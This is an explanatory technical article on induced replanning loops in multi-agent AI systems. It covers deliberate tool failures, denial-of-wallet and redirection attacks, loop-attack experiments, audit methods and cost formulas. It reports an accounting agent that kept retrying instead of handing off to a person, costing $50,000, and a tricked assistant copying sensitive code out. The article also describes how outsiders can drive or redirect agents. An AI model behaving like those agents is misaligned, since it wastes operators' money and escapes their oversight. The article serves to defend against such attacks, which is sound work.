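# Induced replanning loops in multi-agent AI systems: how deliberate tool failures waste resources or redirect agents, and how to limit the damage

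## How agents respond to failures, and how an attacker can use that

In an induced replanning loop, an AI system keeps repeating a step, switching to another route or drawing up a new plan without getting closer to finishing its task, because someone has deliberately made a tool or subordinate agent fail. Each attempt costs money, because model providers and outside services usually charge by use. The attempts can also lead the system to take a route it otherwise wouldn't, such as using a less reliable data source. Controlling something the system depends on can be enough for an attacker to cause such a loop, without a password or access to the language model.

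Replanning loops grow out of agents' ability to continue after a failure, which developers build in on purpose. Networks drop connections and services go down for maintenance every day, so an agent that gave up at the first error would be of little use.

### One cycle of an agent's work

A large language model on its own only produces text. It becomes the core of an agent when a program carries out actions based on that text. *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent into four parts. The language model interprets the request and picks the next action. The tools are outside functions the agent can call, such as a web search or a database query. A planning component, often a structured prompt, guides the model in choosing its steps, and a memory stores earlier exchanges. Many agents plan with a scheme called ReAct, in which the model checks at each stage whether its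 last action was the right one.

Larger jobs often go to several agents at once. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, makes the plan, hands out subtasks and revises the plan when results come back. A sub-agent carries out one subtask and reports a result or a failure.

Take a manufacturer whose purchasing department wants a report on a supplier of valves before it renews the contract. The orchestrator has a search agent that reads the public web, a database agent that queries the firm's own purchasing records through a database tool, and a writing agent that drafts the text. One cycle runs like this:

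1. **Plan.** The orchestrator's model receives the request and a description of each sub-agent. It writes a plan: collect recent news about the supplier, fetch two years of deliveries and defects, write the report.
2. **Call.** The orchestrator passes the delivery subtask to the database agent. That agent's model writes a short structured text that names the database tool and gives the supplier's number and the dates. Ordinary software reads this text and runs the query.
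3. **Result.** The tool returns rows of data or an error. The software adds whatever came back to the text that the database agent's model reads next. The database agent then makes another call or reports to the orchestrator.
4. **Revised plan.** The orchestrator's model reads the report next to the original request and the steps still open. It keeps the plan, changes it or ends the run.

Then the cycle starts again with the next step. The model's output after each result determines whether the cycle repeats, so the number of cycles isn't fixed in advance. A programmer can cap the number, but the cap does little unless it covers the whole cycle. Errors also reach the model as text to interpret, just as data does. The model may respond to an error with anything its tools permit, whereas a conventional program has a written branch for each error code it expects.

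### Retry, fallback and replanning

Suppose the database tool now starts to fail. The database agent sends its query and gets a timeout.

The simplest response is a retry, which repeats the same operation with the same or slightly changed arguments. Retries work well against transient failures, which are those that a repeat can clear, such as a lost connection, a restarting server, or a rate limit (a cap on the requests a service accepts in a given period) that resets after a minute. They can't fix a permanent failure, such as a query to a table that an administrator has deleted. A timeout looks much the same in both cases, so the agent has to guess which kind of failure it faces.

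A fallback replaces the preferred tool, agent or route with an alternative. The database agent might read a backup copy of the database or last month's spreadsheet export. This keeps the work going through an outage that may last all day. But the alternative is usually worse in some way. The export is a month out of date, and perhaps nobody checks it for errors.

Replanning goes further and changes the remaining steps of the plan. The orchestrator might split the two-year query into eight quarterly ones, drop the section on defects, or ask the search agent to look for public information about the supplier's deliveries. In ordinary operation, replanning makes an orchestrator more useful than a fixed script, because the model writes its first plan before it has much information. For example, if the supplier merged with another firm last year, its records are filed under two supplier numbers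 and the original query misses half of them. A good orchestrator detects this and adds a query for the second number.

The three responses are nested, so a loop can form even when every component is working as designed. The database agent retries until it reaches its limit, then tries the export, which does not cover the dates, and reports a failure. The orchestrator writes a new plan, which still includes the delivery figures because the purchasing department asked for them. It therefore calls the database agent again, and in many designs the agent's retry count restarts at zero. Each component stays within its own limit, but no limit applies to the run as a whole. A no-progress loop is activity that repeats in this way without bringing the task closer to completion.

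All this assumes an explicit failure, one signalled by a timeout or an error code. In an implicit failure, the tool returns a correctly formatted response with the wrong content. For example, the database tool might return a table with no rows. The database agent could then report that the supplier made no deliveries, and the writing agent could put that in the report. Or the orchestrator might infer that an established supplier must have delivered something and send the query back, which starts a loop even though no component signalled an error.

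### The accounting agent that nobody attacked

One well-documented loop of this kind happened without an attacker. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) brought it to a wider readership, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays the sequence of events.

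A global financial firm was using an AI agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger. The agent met a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data that was not in the standard form. It called a formatting tool, which failed. The agent then kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or passing it to a person, and each attempt set off more paid calls. In less than an hour it made over 15,000 calls and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. That is more than four calls a second at roughly three dollars each, so a daily cost report would have shown the problem too late.

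Besides running up the bill, the loop disrupted live business transactions, because the agent had direct read and write access to internal billing databases. Churchill points out that reconciling a ledger requires only reading it and at most proposing changes, so an agent with narrower rights would have wasted the money without disrupting transactions.

Adversarial testing could have caught the fault, although Churchill also concludes that no amount of it would have, because there was nothing adversarial to find. A penetration test that looks only for intruders would probably have missed the fault, but a tester who corrupted a record and made the formatting tool fail would have found it. Such a test is a failure injection, which means deliberately causing or faking a failure, whether to attack a system or to examine it. The incident shows that a single permanent failure can start a wasteful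 loop. A person able to place a malformed record in such a ledger could therefore have started the same loop on purpose, though nobody demonstrated this in this case.

### Who can cause failures, and to what end

Several kinds of people are in a position to make part of an agent system fail. They differ in how much they control.

| Who | What this person controls | What can go wrong in the supplier report |
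|---|---|---|
| Provider of a tool | The tool's responses, their timing and the text of its errors | The company that hosts the database lets chosen queries time out or returns empty tables |
| Author of content that an agent reads | A web page, document or data record | The search agent keeps meeting broken or contradictory pages and never gets a usable answer |
| Author of a third-party extension | Code that sits between an agent and a tool | A connector drops the database agent's queries or garbles the replies |
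| Someone who has compromised a sub-agent | Everything that sub-agent reports | The database agent reports failures for queries that in fact succeeded |
| Someone who exhausts a shared rate limit | Only the number of requests that count against the limit | The database service refuses the agent's queries because another user has spent the quota |

The last of these people needs the least access, since an account on the same service may be enough. The victim's own retries can make the problem worse because they often count against the quota too. The provider of a tool has the most control, because it can choose which calls fail and let just enough succeed to keep the agent trying.

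Attackers already occupy some of these positions. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal observed attackers distributing backdoors and password-stealing programs as "skills", which are add-on packages for an AI agent called OpenClaw. A month later, Mandiant responded to many incidents linked to a group it tracks as UNC6780. Among other things, the group manipulated AI coding assistants through prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model processes. These attackers wanted credentials and data, and the cases are not evidence of deliberate loops, but they do show that a hostile extension is a realistic starting point.

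The threat model also assumes that the attacker cannot change the orchestrator's code or standing instructions, the model itself, the user's request, the spending limits or the logs, and does not hold the credentials of components other than the one under attack. Someone who could do these things would have simpler ways to cause harm. Defences depend on this assumption, because a limit protects the system only if the attacker cannot tamper with it. The assumption should be checked in each system, because an extension that runs inside the same process as the orchestrator may be able to alter the orchestrator's memory, and its author then counts as an insider.

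An attacker needs to know little about the agent. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not see the model's internals or the details of the agent's framework, and who had only an idea of some of the agent's functions. An outsider can guess those functions or discover them by using the agent. A tool provider who makes calls fail may not need to know the agent's functions at all.

Such an attacker may aim to waste the victim's resources. The victim pays for model calls, uses up its quotas, or gets the result too late for it to be useful, as when a supplier report arrives after the contract renewal. Security writers call an attack that runs up the victim's bill a denial of wallet, by analogy with denial of service, which makes a system unavailable. *Denial of Wallet in AI*, an article by the security vendor Prompt Security, lists endless retries of a failing tool call and delegation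 of the same work to several agents among the things an attacker may try to provoke, but does not tie them to particular incidents.

The other aim is redirection, in which the attacker blocks the source the system would normally use so that it turns to another. Suppose the supplier wants a flattering report. It has no access to the manufacturer's purchasing records, but an accomplice exhausts the rate limit on the database service. The orchestrator replans and has the search agent look up delivery performance, which turns up the figures that the supplier publishes about itself. The run finishes on time and at normal cost. This attack requires no false instructions to the agents, although an attacker who also writes the error message can try to steer the new plan more directly.

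Permissions alone do not prevent this, because the substitute route is usually one the system is allowed to use. Pogorelec describes a test in which Mandiant persuaded an internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository that the testers controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal code to the repository, and the transfer was permitted because GitHub was an approved domain. The testers did not cause any failures, but the same check would also allow an agent to fall back to an untrustworthy destination on an approved domain.

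### The first experiments with induced loops

The idea of attacking an agent by making it malfunction, without asking it for anything obviously harmful, goes back to *Breaking Agents*, a 2024 preprint that appeared at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025. *Breaking Agents* tested attacks modeled on denial of service, including a loop attack, meant to keep an agent repeating itself until it reached its iteration limit, and a wrong-action attack, meant to make it do something harmless but irrelevant.

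The researchers used an emulator to cover a wide range of situations, with 144 test cases and more than 300 tools simulated by a language model. They also built two working agents for more realistic tests, one that handles email through Gmail and one that analyses CSV spreadsheets. The table shows the share of tasks that failed when the attack used injected instructions.

| Set-up | No attack | Loop attack | Wrong-action attack |
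|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated agents, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% | 26.4% |
| Emulated agents, GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% | not reported |
| Emulated agents, Claude-2 | 10.5% | 88.1% | not reported |
| Email agent, attack in the user's request | 0% | 90% | 75% |
| CSV agent, attack in the user's request | 0% | 85% | 90% |
| Email agent, attack in an email it reads | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| CSV agent, attack in a file it reads | 0% | 0% | 0% |
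| One email agent passing the attack to others | not reported | 30% | 50% |
| CSV agent passing the attack to an email agent | not reported | 80% | 75% |

The often-quoted success rates above 80 percent come mostly from attacks placed in the user's own request, which an outsider can rarely alter. When the attack was in content that the agent read, which is much closer to what an outsider can do, it caused a loop in a fifth of cases on the email agent and never on the CSV agent. But although the CSV agent resisted hostile files, an attacker who controlled it directly could use its output to disrupt the downstream email agent in about 80 percent of cases.

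The models in these experiments are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents fail. GPT-4 was more robust than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to its stronger reasoning. Claude-2 doesn't fit that explanation well, because it failed less often than GPT-3.5-Turbo without an attack but far more often under attack. Competence at the normal task therefore did not guarantee resistance. The researchers found no strong correlation between the number of tools an agent had and its failure rate, though the loop attack succeeded against all five emulated agents that used the messaging service Twilio.

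As a simple defence, they also had the model check whether an instruction was harmful or broke its usage policy before carrying it out. The model flagged every instruction to steal data and none of the instructions to loop. When they asked it to check for deliberate malfunction instead, it flagged 20 percent of the complete prompts that contained a loop attack. These low detection rates are to be expected, because agents often repeat actions for good reasons.

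Defenders can draw only limited conclusions from these experiments. The agents themselves judged whether they had completed each task, with the researchers checking a random sample by hand, and the rates count unfinished tasks without measuring money or time. More importantly, the loops came from injected instructions, not from failing tools. The researchers mention in passing that loops are one of the most common natural failures of agents and happen when an agent lacks the information it needs for its next step. A failing tool withholds that information, so induced failures could plausibly produce the same loops. However, the percentages do not apply to attacks through failing tools, and the money and time such attacks waste would need to be measured separately.

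### Where security standards place the problem

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP (2026) issued the current edition of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models on 3 August 2026, drawing on thousands of real security incidents. Wasteful loops fit the category of unbounded consumption, which is sixth in the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Older audit documents may cite the category as LLM10:2025, its label in the previous edition. SC Media's series on that edition said the category also includes excessive use of pay-per-query services and the copying of a model through carefully crafted queries.

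Redirection fits less well under that heading, since a redirected run may consume no more than a normal one. It is closer to excessive agency, third on the 2026 list, which concerns systems with more freedom to act than their task requires. Prompt Security observes that the two risks can compound each other, because each additional action an agent is allowed to take is also one that someone can make it repeat. The accounting agent had both problems, since it had no limit on its calls and had write access that a reconciliation job did not need. An assessor who treats an exposed loop only as a consumption risk will tend to look for a spending cap and may not check what the agents use instead when their preferred tool is down.

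## Finding the loops that an outsider can drive

Before anyone can limit the damage from a replanning loop, they have to know where in the system one could form. A feedback path is a route by which an output, result or error leads back to another model call, tool call or agent run. Every agent has at least one, because calling a tool and reading the result already forms such a path, so an audit can't aim to remove them all. It looks for the paths that an outsider can keep going and that no limit stops. The work has four steps:

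1. List every feedback path. Start from each action that costs money or changes something outside the system, and follow both its result and its error to whatever runs next. Include the retries inside software libraries and the scheduler that restarts a crashed run, which the people who wrote the agent may never have looked at.
2. Name the controller, meaning whatever determines whether the path runs once more.
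3. Ask who can influence the controller. The influence may be indirect, as when someone exhausts a shared rate limit and the resulting error makes an orchestrator replan.
4. Check whether an effective bound covers the path. An effective bound is a limit that covers the whole path and that neither the model nor a tool can lift. Find the code that enforces it, since a number in a settings file may do nothing. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, checked their own work on limiting agents and six times found a limit that stood in a readable place but that nothing enforced.

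### What keeps a loop going

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts controllers into five kinds and calls a controller mixed when several kinds apply. The examples and the last column show what each kind means for an auditor.

| Controller | Example | Who could keep the loop going |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | A program fetches twelve monthly delivery files, one after another | No outsider, as long as the number of files is fixed |
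| Model output | An agent continues until its model stops requesting tools | Anyone whose text or data the model reads |
| Tool result | An agent asks an export tool for its status until the export is complete | The tool's provider, or the author of an extension in between |
| Exception | A program repeats a query whenever it gets an error | Anyone who can cause the error |
| Outside state | An agent waits for a file to appear in a shared folder | Anyone who can withhold or delete the file |

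In practice, the model's output often controls whether a loop continues. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven agent programs, most of them coding assistants in versions from July 2026. One of them, Pi, has no cap on turns and runs until its model stops calling tools. Its developers document this as a deliberate choice. OpenCode also has no cap by default, but it asks the user for permission after three identical tool calls in a row. Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default and Hermes after 90 steps. Someone working at a terminal can interrupt such a program, but there may be nobody watching when a supplier report runs overnight.

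A loop that has an exit can still run indefinitely. *Agentproof* (2026) presents a checker for agent workflows that traces which steps can reach an end point and flags any step in a cycle with no way out. The check is fast and worth running. However, a loop that ends when the model returns a valid plan will pass, even if an attacker can keep the model from ever returning one.

### Why a sub-agent's turn limit leaves the outer loop open

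In the supplier-report system, the database agent's turn count can restart each time the orchestrator reassigns the delivery subtask. Suppose the agent may take at most ten turns per assignment, where a turn is one model call and the tool calls that follow from it. If the query keeps failing, the agent can take 300 turns over 30 assignments without exceeding its limit, and the orchestrator's model will also have run about 30 times.

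Microsoft's *Agents as tools*, a guide for developers who let one agent call another, treats each delegation as a full agent run: the inner agent calls its own model and perhaps its own tools. The outer agent's model chooses when to delegate. Hou and colleagues describe a similar case where an evaluator keeps sending an agent's work back. A cap on the agent's turns does not cover that cycle unless it also constrains the evaluator's path.

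A limit covers a loop only if each pass uses up part of the limit and nothing in the loop restores it. Exceptions are easy to overlook. Hermes, for instance, adds back the steps in which its agent executes code, so an auditor would have to check whether a loop made up only of such steps ever reaches the 90-step limit.

Giving every component its own limit does not solve the problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider two steps in a workflow, each of which can send the other back for repair. A repair has to restore the attempts of the step it restarts, or that step could do nothing. If each step also counts only its own repairs, the two can repair each other forever, with both counters still showing credit. The researchers prove that the run must end if a single counter limits the repair rounds for the whole run and nothing ever resets it. With at most R repair rounds, and at most m₁, m₂, …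 mₙ attempts for the n steps in any one round, the total number of attempts A satisfies

A ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ).

For example, three steps with four attempts each and two repair rounds can make at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. An auditor can work this out from the settings before the system runs. The proof assumes that each call finishes, and it does not cover runs that are waiting for a person.

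The counter also has to survive a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep theirs in a permanent log. When they removed the code that reads the count from the log, the test for that safeguard ran forever, because a count in memory resets to zero at every restart. An outsider who can crash the process could reset such a count at will.

### How IAL-Scan searches source code

Hou and colleagues automated much of this audit with IAL-Scan, a scanner published in July 2026. It uses static analysis, examining the source code of agents written in Python without running it. It searches for what they call infinite agentic loops, feedback paths that can repeatedly trigger costly actions, or make stored data grow, with no effective bound.

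One example comes from Bisheng, an open-source agent platform. Its code for calling the company Moonshot's models contains a loop that ends only when the model returns a reply without a tool call. When the reply contains a call for a web search, the code adds that call and a tool message to the conversation, then sends the longer conversation back to the model.

IAL-Scan translates code from eight agent frameworks, among them LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, into one vocabulary called Agent IR (for "intermediate representation"). It does this because frameworks express the same behaviour in different ways. For example, a loop may be an ordinary `while` statement, or it may come from two lines that register workflow steps, which the framework then runs in a circle. Agent IR records the functions and agents that run, the controllers, the calls to models and tools, the changes to stored data,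 any limits and exits, and the relations between all of these. In Bisheng's case, the loop becomes a controller that depends on model output, the model call becomes a costly invocation, and the growing conversation becomes a state update. If the scanner can't determine which function a call leads to, it marks the target as unresolved.

IAL-Scan builds a dependence graph from these records. Its nodes are the controllers, the costly calls, the growing data and the parts of the program that contain them. Its edges show how execution passes between nodes, including transitions that aren't written as direct calls in the source, such as a handoff between agents.

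The scanner then looks for cycles by finding strongly connected components, groups of nodes in which every node has a path to every other. This search only has to establish that a loop can occur, so it ignores exits and limits, which affect whether the loop stops. The scanner keeps a cycle if a path leads to it from one of the agent's entry points and it contains an agent action, a costly call or growing data. It drops common harmless loops, such as those that read a long result page by page.

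To check whether each remaining cycle is bounded, IAL-Scan identifies and classifies its controller, then looks for a limit on either the controller or the part of the program around the cycle. Bisheng's code has a `break` statement and an exit from the outer loop, but neither counts as a bound, because the `break` ends only the processing of individual tool requests and the exit depends on the model. The scanner accepts a framework's default limit or one set through configuration. Someone auditing a live system should also check the limit's actual value, since an operator may have raised it too high to protect anything.

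**Pruning by a language model.** Finally, a language model (GPT-5.5 in the main experiment) reviews the ambiguous candidates. It receives an excerpt with the cycle, its controller and any possible limits, and may suggest a reason to discard the candidate, for example that the code runs only in tests. The scanner accepts the reason only if the excerpt supports it and the static analysis does not contradict it. The model cannot add findings.

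### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories containing 33 million lines of Python. They had filtered out frameworks, tutorials and isolated examples to leave applications. The static stages produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74 findings. Two of the researchers reviewed each finding by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

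| Pattern | Confirmed cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations among agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through agent runners, delegation or evaluators | 5 | 4 |

The researchers also assigned each case one or more root causes. All 68 cases lacked a strong bound. In 28, a tool controlled the retry. These cases matter most for induced failures because anyone who can make that tool fail may be able to keep the loop going. In 26, the model controlled termination. In 19, the conversation or other stored data grew with each pass, so later passes would use more resources than earlier ones.

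These cases may be easier to exploit than the study suggests. Hou and colleagues assumed that the tools were trustworthy and that an attacker could only supply normal inputs, such as requests, documents and web addresses, but a hostile tool provider has more control.

One confirmed retry loop is in the planner of LiteRAG, another open-source project. The program sets a success flag to false and loops until the flag is true. On each pass, it requests a plan from the model and tries to parse the reply into a structure it can use. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and calls the model again. If parsing succeeds but the plan is rejected, the program resets the flag to false and repeats the same model call. It doesn't count the attempts, and the loop has no time limit or token budget.

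In terms of the four steps, the feedback path runs from the model call through the parser and back. The controller is mixed, since both the model's output and the parser's errors can prolong the loop. Anyone whose text reaches the planner's model might be able to influence the loop, and no existing limit covers it. A single cap on attempts that counts both kinds of failure would bound the loop. A capable model is unlikely to produce a long series of unusable replies by chance, so the developers may never notice the loop in ordinary use.

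The weakness also appears in code from large companies. An assistant that Nvidia publishes as a template for developers calls its model again whenever the reply is empty, each time adding a message that asks for a real answer. It has no retry cap either, and the added messages give the model more text to process on every attempt.

All 68 cases are structural weaknesses that the researchers found by reading code. They did not observe anyone attacking these projects, and they did not show that an outsider can make LiteRAG's model return unusable plans indefinitely.

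### What the scan leaves out

Of IAL-Scan's 74 findings, 68 were genuine, which gives it a precision of 91.9 percent. The six false alarms were real feedback paths, but each had a limit that the scanner failed to trace, such as a counter outside the loop body. Precision does not account for missed loops, so a scanner can have high precision and still miss most of them.

To look for loops that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues had a coding agent and a plain language model search the 264 projects where it had found candidates. They then checked 239 places that only these two methods had flagged, and found seven genuine loops. Nobody searched the other 6,285 projects by another method. The 47 affected projects, 0.7 percent of the collection, are therefore a lower limit, and the true share may be far higher.

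The language model is the least stable part of the scanner. The static stages gave the same 340 candidates every time, but the lists pruned by the model contained 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases over three runs. With GPT-5.4-mini as the model, the number fell to 41. Pruning makes sense in a search through thousands of projects, because 272 of the 340 candidates were false alarms. Someone auditing a single system can skip it, because the 264 projects averaged about 1.3 candidates each, few enough to review by hand. The static stages took under four seconds per project.

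Static analysis also misses loops that are visible only in the meaning of what the agents write. An orchestrator might ask for delivery figures, then for shipment data, then for a list of goods received, and get an empty table each time. In the code, these look like three useful queries. Hou and colleagues excluded such cases from the start, and catching them requires monitoring the system while it runs. Static analysis may also count a loop as protected because it has a limit of 200 turns, even though an attacker can waste all 200.

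### Searching by running the agent

A scanner that reads code can't show that a weakness is exploitable. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) therefore combines static analysis with experiments on running agents. Its tool, AgentDoS, searches for requests that exhaust memory or disk space on the agent's server.

AgentDoS first lists the operations that store data, such as writing a file, and works out whether the agent releases that data after one exchange, at the end of the session, or never. It drops operations that users can't influence or that already have a size limit, and tests the rest by fuzzing. A language model writes requests meant to trigger each operation. AgentDoS sends them to the agent and scores them by how close they came to triggering the operation and how much memory or disk space they used. The model then revises the highest-scoring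 requests. AgentDoS reports a flaw only when the agent stops responding, so every reported flaw has been demonstrated.

Luo and colleagues searched 20 widely used open-source agents and found 36 flaws in 16 of them, with no false alarms. Fifteen of the flaws have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The search took about six hours of processor time and $44 in model fees per agent.

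They also report that AgentDoS detects 94.7 percent of flaws, but 36 of the 38 flaws in the benchmark are the tool's own findings. The other two came from a manual check of 103 operations, about 5 percent of those that AgentDoS had not flagged. If that sample is representative, the tool missed roughly 40 flaws in the 20 agents, and its real detection rate is closer to half. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate.

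One of the flaws has the same gap in coverage as a sub-agent's turn limit. The agent limited the number of exchanges per session and the duration of each download, but it never deleted the downloaded files, even after the session ended. An attacker could fill the disk by opening one session after another without exceeding either limit, because neither applied across sessions.

AgentDoS would need changes to find induced replanning loops. An agent in such a loop often keeps responding while its bill grows, and AgentDoS would not count that as a flaw. AgentDoS also varies only the user's requests and leaves the agent's tools working. A tester could keep the method but make tools fail and measure model calls instead of memory. Both AgentDoS and IAL-Scan require source code, so a customer who buys a closed product has to ask the vendor for its feedback paths and limits.

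### An audit of the supplier-report system

The table applies the four steps to the manufacturer's system. The assumptions are that the database agent and the search agent may each take up to ten turns per assignment, that nothing limits how often the orchestrator replans, and that a scheduler restarts the run after a crash.

| Feedback path | Controller | Who could keep it going | Effective bound |
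|---|---|---|---|
| The database agent repeats a failed query | Exception and model output | The company that hosts the database, the author of the connector, anyone who exhausts the rate limit | Ten turns, but only within one assignment |
| The orchestrator assigns the delivery subtask again | Model output | The same people, and anyone who has compromised the database agent | None |
| The search agent tries another web page | Model output | Authors of the pages, including the supplier | Ten turns, but only within one assignment |
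| The writing agent asks the orchestrator for missing figures | Model output | Anyone who can keep the figures from arriving | None |
| The scheduler restarts a crashed run | Exception | Anyone who can cause a crash, for example with a malformed reply | None |

The orchestrator's repeated assignment of the delivery subtask is the first loop to fix, because several kinds of outsider can drive it and each pass starts a full run of the database agent. These repeated runs multiply the ten turns that looked safe on their own. The scheduler is the next thing to fix, because if the system keeps its counters in memory, a crash will reset any limit that the developers add elsewhere.

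The table leaves out the database agent's switch to last month's spreadsheet export because a search for cycles doesn't find a fallback that happens only once. A single switch is still enough for an attacker to redirect the agents, so the auditor should list fallbacks separately and identify who can trigger each one and who controls the alternative source.

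## Estimating what an induced loop costs

Three of the five feedback paths in the supplier-report system have no effective bound. An operator who can't fix them all at once needs to know how much money and time each could waste. Estimating this takes more than counting repetitions, because later repetitions cost more than earlier ones, and one repetition by the orchestrator can contain many by a sub-agent.

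### Why each cycle costs more than the last

Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Output tokens, which the model writes, usually cost more than input tokens, which it reads. In most agents, every call the surrounding program makes to the model sends the whole history, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and all earlier results. Some providers store the conversation themselves, but *Persistent Billable State* (2026) points out that earlier tool results can still count as input on later calls.

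Suppose the first call contains b tokens and each cycle adds d tokens, made up of the agent's request, the error and any comment by the model. The first cycle then reads b tokens, the second b + d, the third b + 2d, and cycle number n reads b + (n − 1)d. Over n cycles, the total is

input tokens = nb + dn(n − 1)/2.

The first term is the cost of sending the starting context n times. The second is the cost of resending everything added since, which grows roughly with the square of the number of cycles. *Persistent Billable State* gives the same formula for tool results that stay in the history.

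With a starting context of 8,000 tokens and 1,500 tokens added per cycle, ten cycles use 80,000 + 67,500 = 147,500 input tokens. Twenty cycles use 160,000 + 285,000 = 445,000, about three times as many. The last column of the table shows the effect of caching, assuming a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price.

| Cycles | Input tokens in the last cycle | Input tokens in total | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
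|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 14,000 | 55,000 | 18,100 |
| 10 | 21,500 | 147,500 | 34,100 |
| 20 | 36,500 | 445,000 | 77,350 |
| 40 | 66,500 | 1,490,000 | 208,850 |

An operator can get both quantities from the logs of a few normal runs. The size of the first prompt is b, and the average growth from one prompt to the next is d. Outsiders can influence both. A tool that returns long error messages raises d. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) points out that the agent OpenClaw inserts the description of every enabled skill into every call, so a skill with a long description raises b even if the agent never uses it.

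The formula applies only until the history exceeds the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. Some programs then end the run. Others replace the history with a summary, after which the prompts start growing again from a smaller size.

### What caching changes

With prompt caching, the provider stores its processed version of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later call starts with the same text. This suits agent histories, because each prompt repeats the previous one and adds to the end. In the twenty-cycle example, 36,500 tokens are new and the other 408,500 come from the cache. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, the run costs as much as 77,350 tokens at full price.

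The model still processes 445,000 tokens of history in total, though, and those tokens may still count against a usage quota. Providers also delete cached prompts after a while, so the next call can lose the discount if a tool stalls long enough before failing.

Caching lowers the cost of both attacked and normal runs, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the amplification factor, which is the resources used under attack divided by those used for the same or a comparable task without the attack. Dong and Lu built a malicious OpenClaw skill and recorded cached and uncached tokens separately. In their most demanding setting, more than 90 percent of input tokens came from the cache for all three models. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, Claude Sonnet 4.6's input amplification falls from 5.1 to about 3.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stays at 16.4 because the cached share of its input was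 the same with and without the attack. Dong and Lu's dollar figures are upper limits because they don't include any cache discount.

### How nested retries multiply

Suppose that the tool client, the library that sends queries to the database, makes three attempts before it reports a failure. The database agent calls the tool four times before giving up, and the orchestrator tries three plans. If the database never answers, it receives

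3 × 4 × 3 = 36 tool calls,

although no component has made more than four attempts. One more attempt at each level raises the number to 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. Anyone taking these numbers from a settings file should check whether the setting counts attempts or retries, since three retries after a first try make four attempts.

The levels don't all cost the same. The orchestrator's model writes three plans and the database agent's model chooses twelve calls to the tool client, so the token bill depends on those plans and calls. The client repeats queries without calling a model, so its retries use no tokens, but all 36 queries count against the database's quota and incur any per-query fee.

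Running sub-agents in parallel multiplies the cost further. If the orchestrator restarts four sub-agents whenever one of them fails, the operator pays again for three pieces of work that were already finished. Because the four run at the same time, the delay may be no longer than for a single restart, and a monitor that only measures elapsed time won't detect the extra cost.

Keeping separate histories for each agent reduces the operator's costs. *The Harness Effect* (2026) describes an orchestration program that gives each sub-agent its own context and passes only a short summary back to the parent, so the operator doesn't pay for the parent to reread the sub-agent's exploration. In such a system, the formula applies to each history separately.

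### An estimate for the supplier report

Suppose that in a normal run the orchestrator goes through five cycles and each of the three sub-agents takes four turns. If each agent starts with 8,000 tokens and adds 1,500 per cycle or turn, the orchestrator uses 55,000 input tokens and each sub-agent uses 41,000, for a total of 178,000. At $3 per million input tokens, the input costs about 53 cents.

Now the database fails permanently, and the orchestrator assigns the delivery subtask thirty times, at ten turns each. The costs are:

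- 4,425,000 tokens for the database agent, or 147,500 for each of the thirty assignments
- 1,113,500 tokens for the orchestrator, which now goes through 34 cycles
- 82,000 tokens for the other two sub-agents, as before

The total is about 5.6 million tokens, or just under $17, and the amplification factor is about 32. If the database agent kept one history across all 300 turns, it alone would use almost 70 million tokens, assuming the model could process a history that long.

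Thirty assignments is an arbitrary number, because nothing in this system limits it. When a path has no effective limit, the cost per hour is more useful than a total. If each assignment takes two minutes, the first hour costs about $17, and later hours cost more as the orchestrator's history grows. That is tolerable for one report, but a database provider that fails every query affects every run that uses the database. At $17 each, two hundred such runs a day would cost about $3,400.

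Tokens may also be a small part of the bill. The accounting agent that Mandiant described cost about three dollars per call, whereas a prompt of 8,000 tokens costs 2.4 cents at the price assumed here. An estimate should include every paid service that a cycle uses, such as searches, database queries and rented computing time.

### Delay, quotas and people's time

How long a loop delays the work depends on how the tool fails. If each of the 36 database calls times out after 30 seconds, they take at least 18 minutes. If the database refuses each call immediately, they may take less than a minute. Faster failures also let the agent complete more paid cycles per hour, so a short timeout reduces the delay but can increase the spending rate if nothing limits the number of attempts.

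An operator also cannot infer the delay from the token count. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, gave a coding agent called Qwen-Code a set of tools, some of them malicious. With the model Kimi-K2-Thinking, token use rose 10.9-fold but running time only 2.6-fold. With MiniMax-M2, the average run went from 82 seconds to 2,260, or almost 38 minutes.

A loop can also slow down unrelated runs that share its quotas. On a company's own hardware, it can slow them down by filling shared memory. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an attack on a server while it processed ordinary requests. The attack filled 35 to 74 percent of the memory reserved for ongoing conversations, where normal use typically fills under 1 percent. The ordinary requests ran at roughly half their usual speed, and in one case the speed fell by almost 65 percent. The attack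 also used at least a hundred times as much energy as normal operation.

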